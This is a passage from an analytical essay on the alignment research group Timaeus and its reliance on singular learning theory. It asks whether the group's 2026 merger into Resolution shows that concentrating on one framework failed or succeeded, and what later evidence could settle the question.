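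Separate groups can share ideas too. Hoogland told Filan about ILIAD, a conference that brought together researchers in SLT, agent foundations and computational mechanics. A conference costs little and lets each group keep its focus, but it happens far less often than conversations in a shared office.

The figures in the table are too optimistic because they assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives before any theory can help, and that each approach has a 20 per cent chance of success if there is enough time. Each approach still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten separate groups succeeds falls from 65 to 45 per cent. Approaches inside one organisation share further risks because they depend on the same budget, leadership and tools.

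### How narrow was Timaeus?

Timaeus's mission was broader than SLT from the start. Its leaders kept in touch with other theorists through events such as ILIAD, and Hoogland looked for questions in other people's research that SLT might help answer.

Timaeus's methods widened as well. In late 2024 Hoogland told Filan that developmental interpretability was only part of what SLT could offer. Developmental interpretability follows the loss landscape through training, but researchers can also study how the landscape around a single trained network changes with the data. That work had only just begun, and it led to susceptibilities and patterning, which became two of Timaeus's main lines of research. Its researchers also used ordinary mechanistic interpretability throughout.

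The theory itself stayed fixed, however. Timaeus acknowledged in early 2025 that people can study how networks develop without SLT, but wrote that its central focus had always been quantities from the theory. Hoogland went further in his series *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), writing that he expected understanding the geometry of the loss landscape to be equivalent to understanding a network's internal structure, how that structure generalises and how to control what forms. If that is true, there is little reason to look for a second framework.

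In a comment on the 2024 proposal, Gleave wrote that if SLT proved a dead end, he would expect the team to "eventually recognize that" and turn to other valuable directions. He based this on the past performance of the team, which he advised informally. His prediction is hard to test because Timaeus never announced what result would count as a dead end, and the evidence on SLT was mixed enough for a reasonable person to continue. When the tools had problems, the researchers improved the sampler or derived a new quantity from the same theory. An outsider could not easily tell whether they were persisting with a promising idea or were reluctant to leave a failing one.

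Timaeus's research therefore depended on one framework, though its stated purpose did not. This difference mattered in 2026 because its leaders could join a broader organisation without giving up their mission.

### What the merger says about concentration

One reading is that relying on a single framework failed. This is a reconstruction, but it has some support. Timaeus missed its target for new alignment techniques, and its leaders then signed a statement that SLT could not provide the full picture. On this reading, Gleave's change of course came in the form of a merger.

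Manifund sees the same event as a triumph for an early bet, although its calculation measures money raised. A stronger argument for success would be that Timaeus took a neglected theory, built tools and a team around it, then brought them to an organisation that could combine them with other work. Resolution, which was recruiting at the time, describes Timaeus in this way, as one of the few alignment programmes to connect pure theory with applications at the scale of a billion parameters. Manifund's view is in some tension with its 2025 praise of regranting as "a decentralizing force" that creates independent organisations instead of concentrating talent in AI labs or large charities, because Timaeus, its leading example, then joined a large charity.

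The merger may also be very weak evidence about concentration. Timaeus's partners left the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, which did not depend on SLT, to join the new organisation. The founders' other reasons, including short timelines, better AI tools and a funder ready to move quickly, would have applied to almost any small group of theorists. This reading is also a reconstruction, but it fits the known facts best because it explains why both partners moved without assuming that either had failed.

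What happens to SLT inside Resolution would be better evidence. If concentrating on SLT had failed, the researchers from Timaeus would probably move gradually to other areas and their tools would fall out of use, especially after direct comparisons with simpler methods. Notes from before the merger showing that the leaders had lost confidence in SLT would be even stronger evidence.

If the years of focus were a successful first phase, researchers in other areas should begin to rely on what Timaeus built. For example, a team working on debate might use susceptibilities to choose when to intervene in training, and get better results than a team that tracked only the loss or the curvature. The first team would have to name the baseline and the measure of success in advance, because a newly merged organisation has a strong incentive to conclude that its parts work well together.

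If the merger had little to do with concentration on one theory, SLT research might continue as before, with better funding and few links to the other teams. Other small groups would merge when offered similar money, whether they had one theory or several. Published figures on how Resolution divides its staff and computing power between areas would help outsiders tell these cases apart, but only alongside the research results, because a shrinking SLT team could mean that the theory had failed, that another area had become more urgent, or that Murfet had left.
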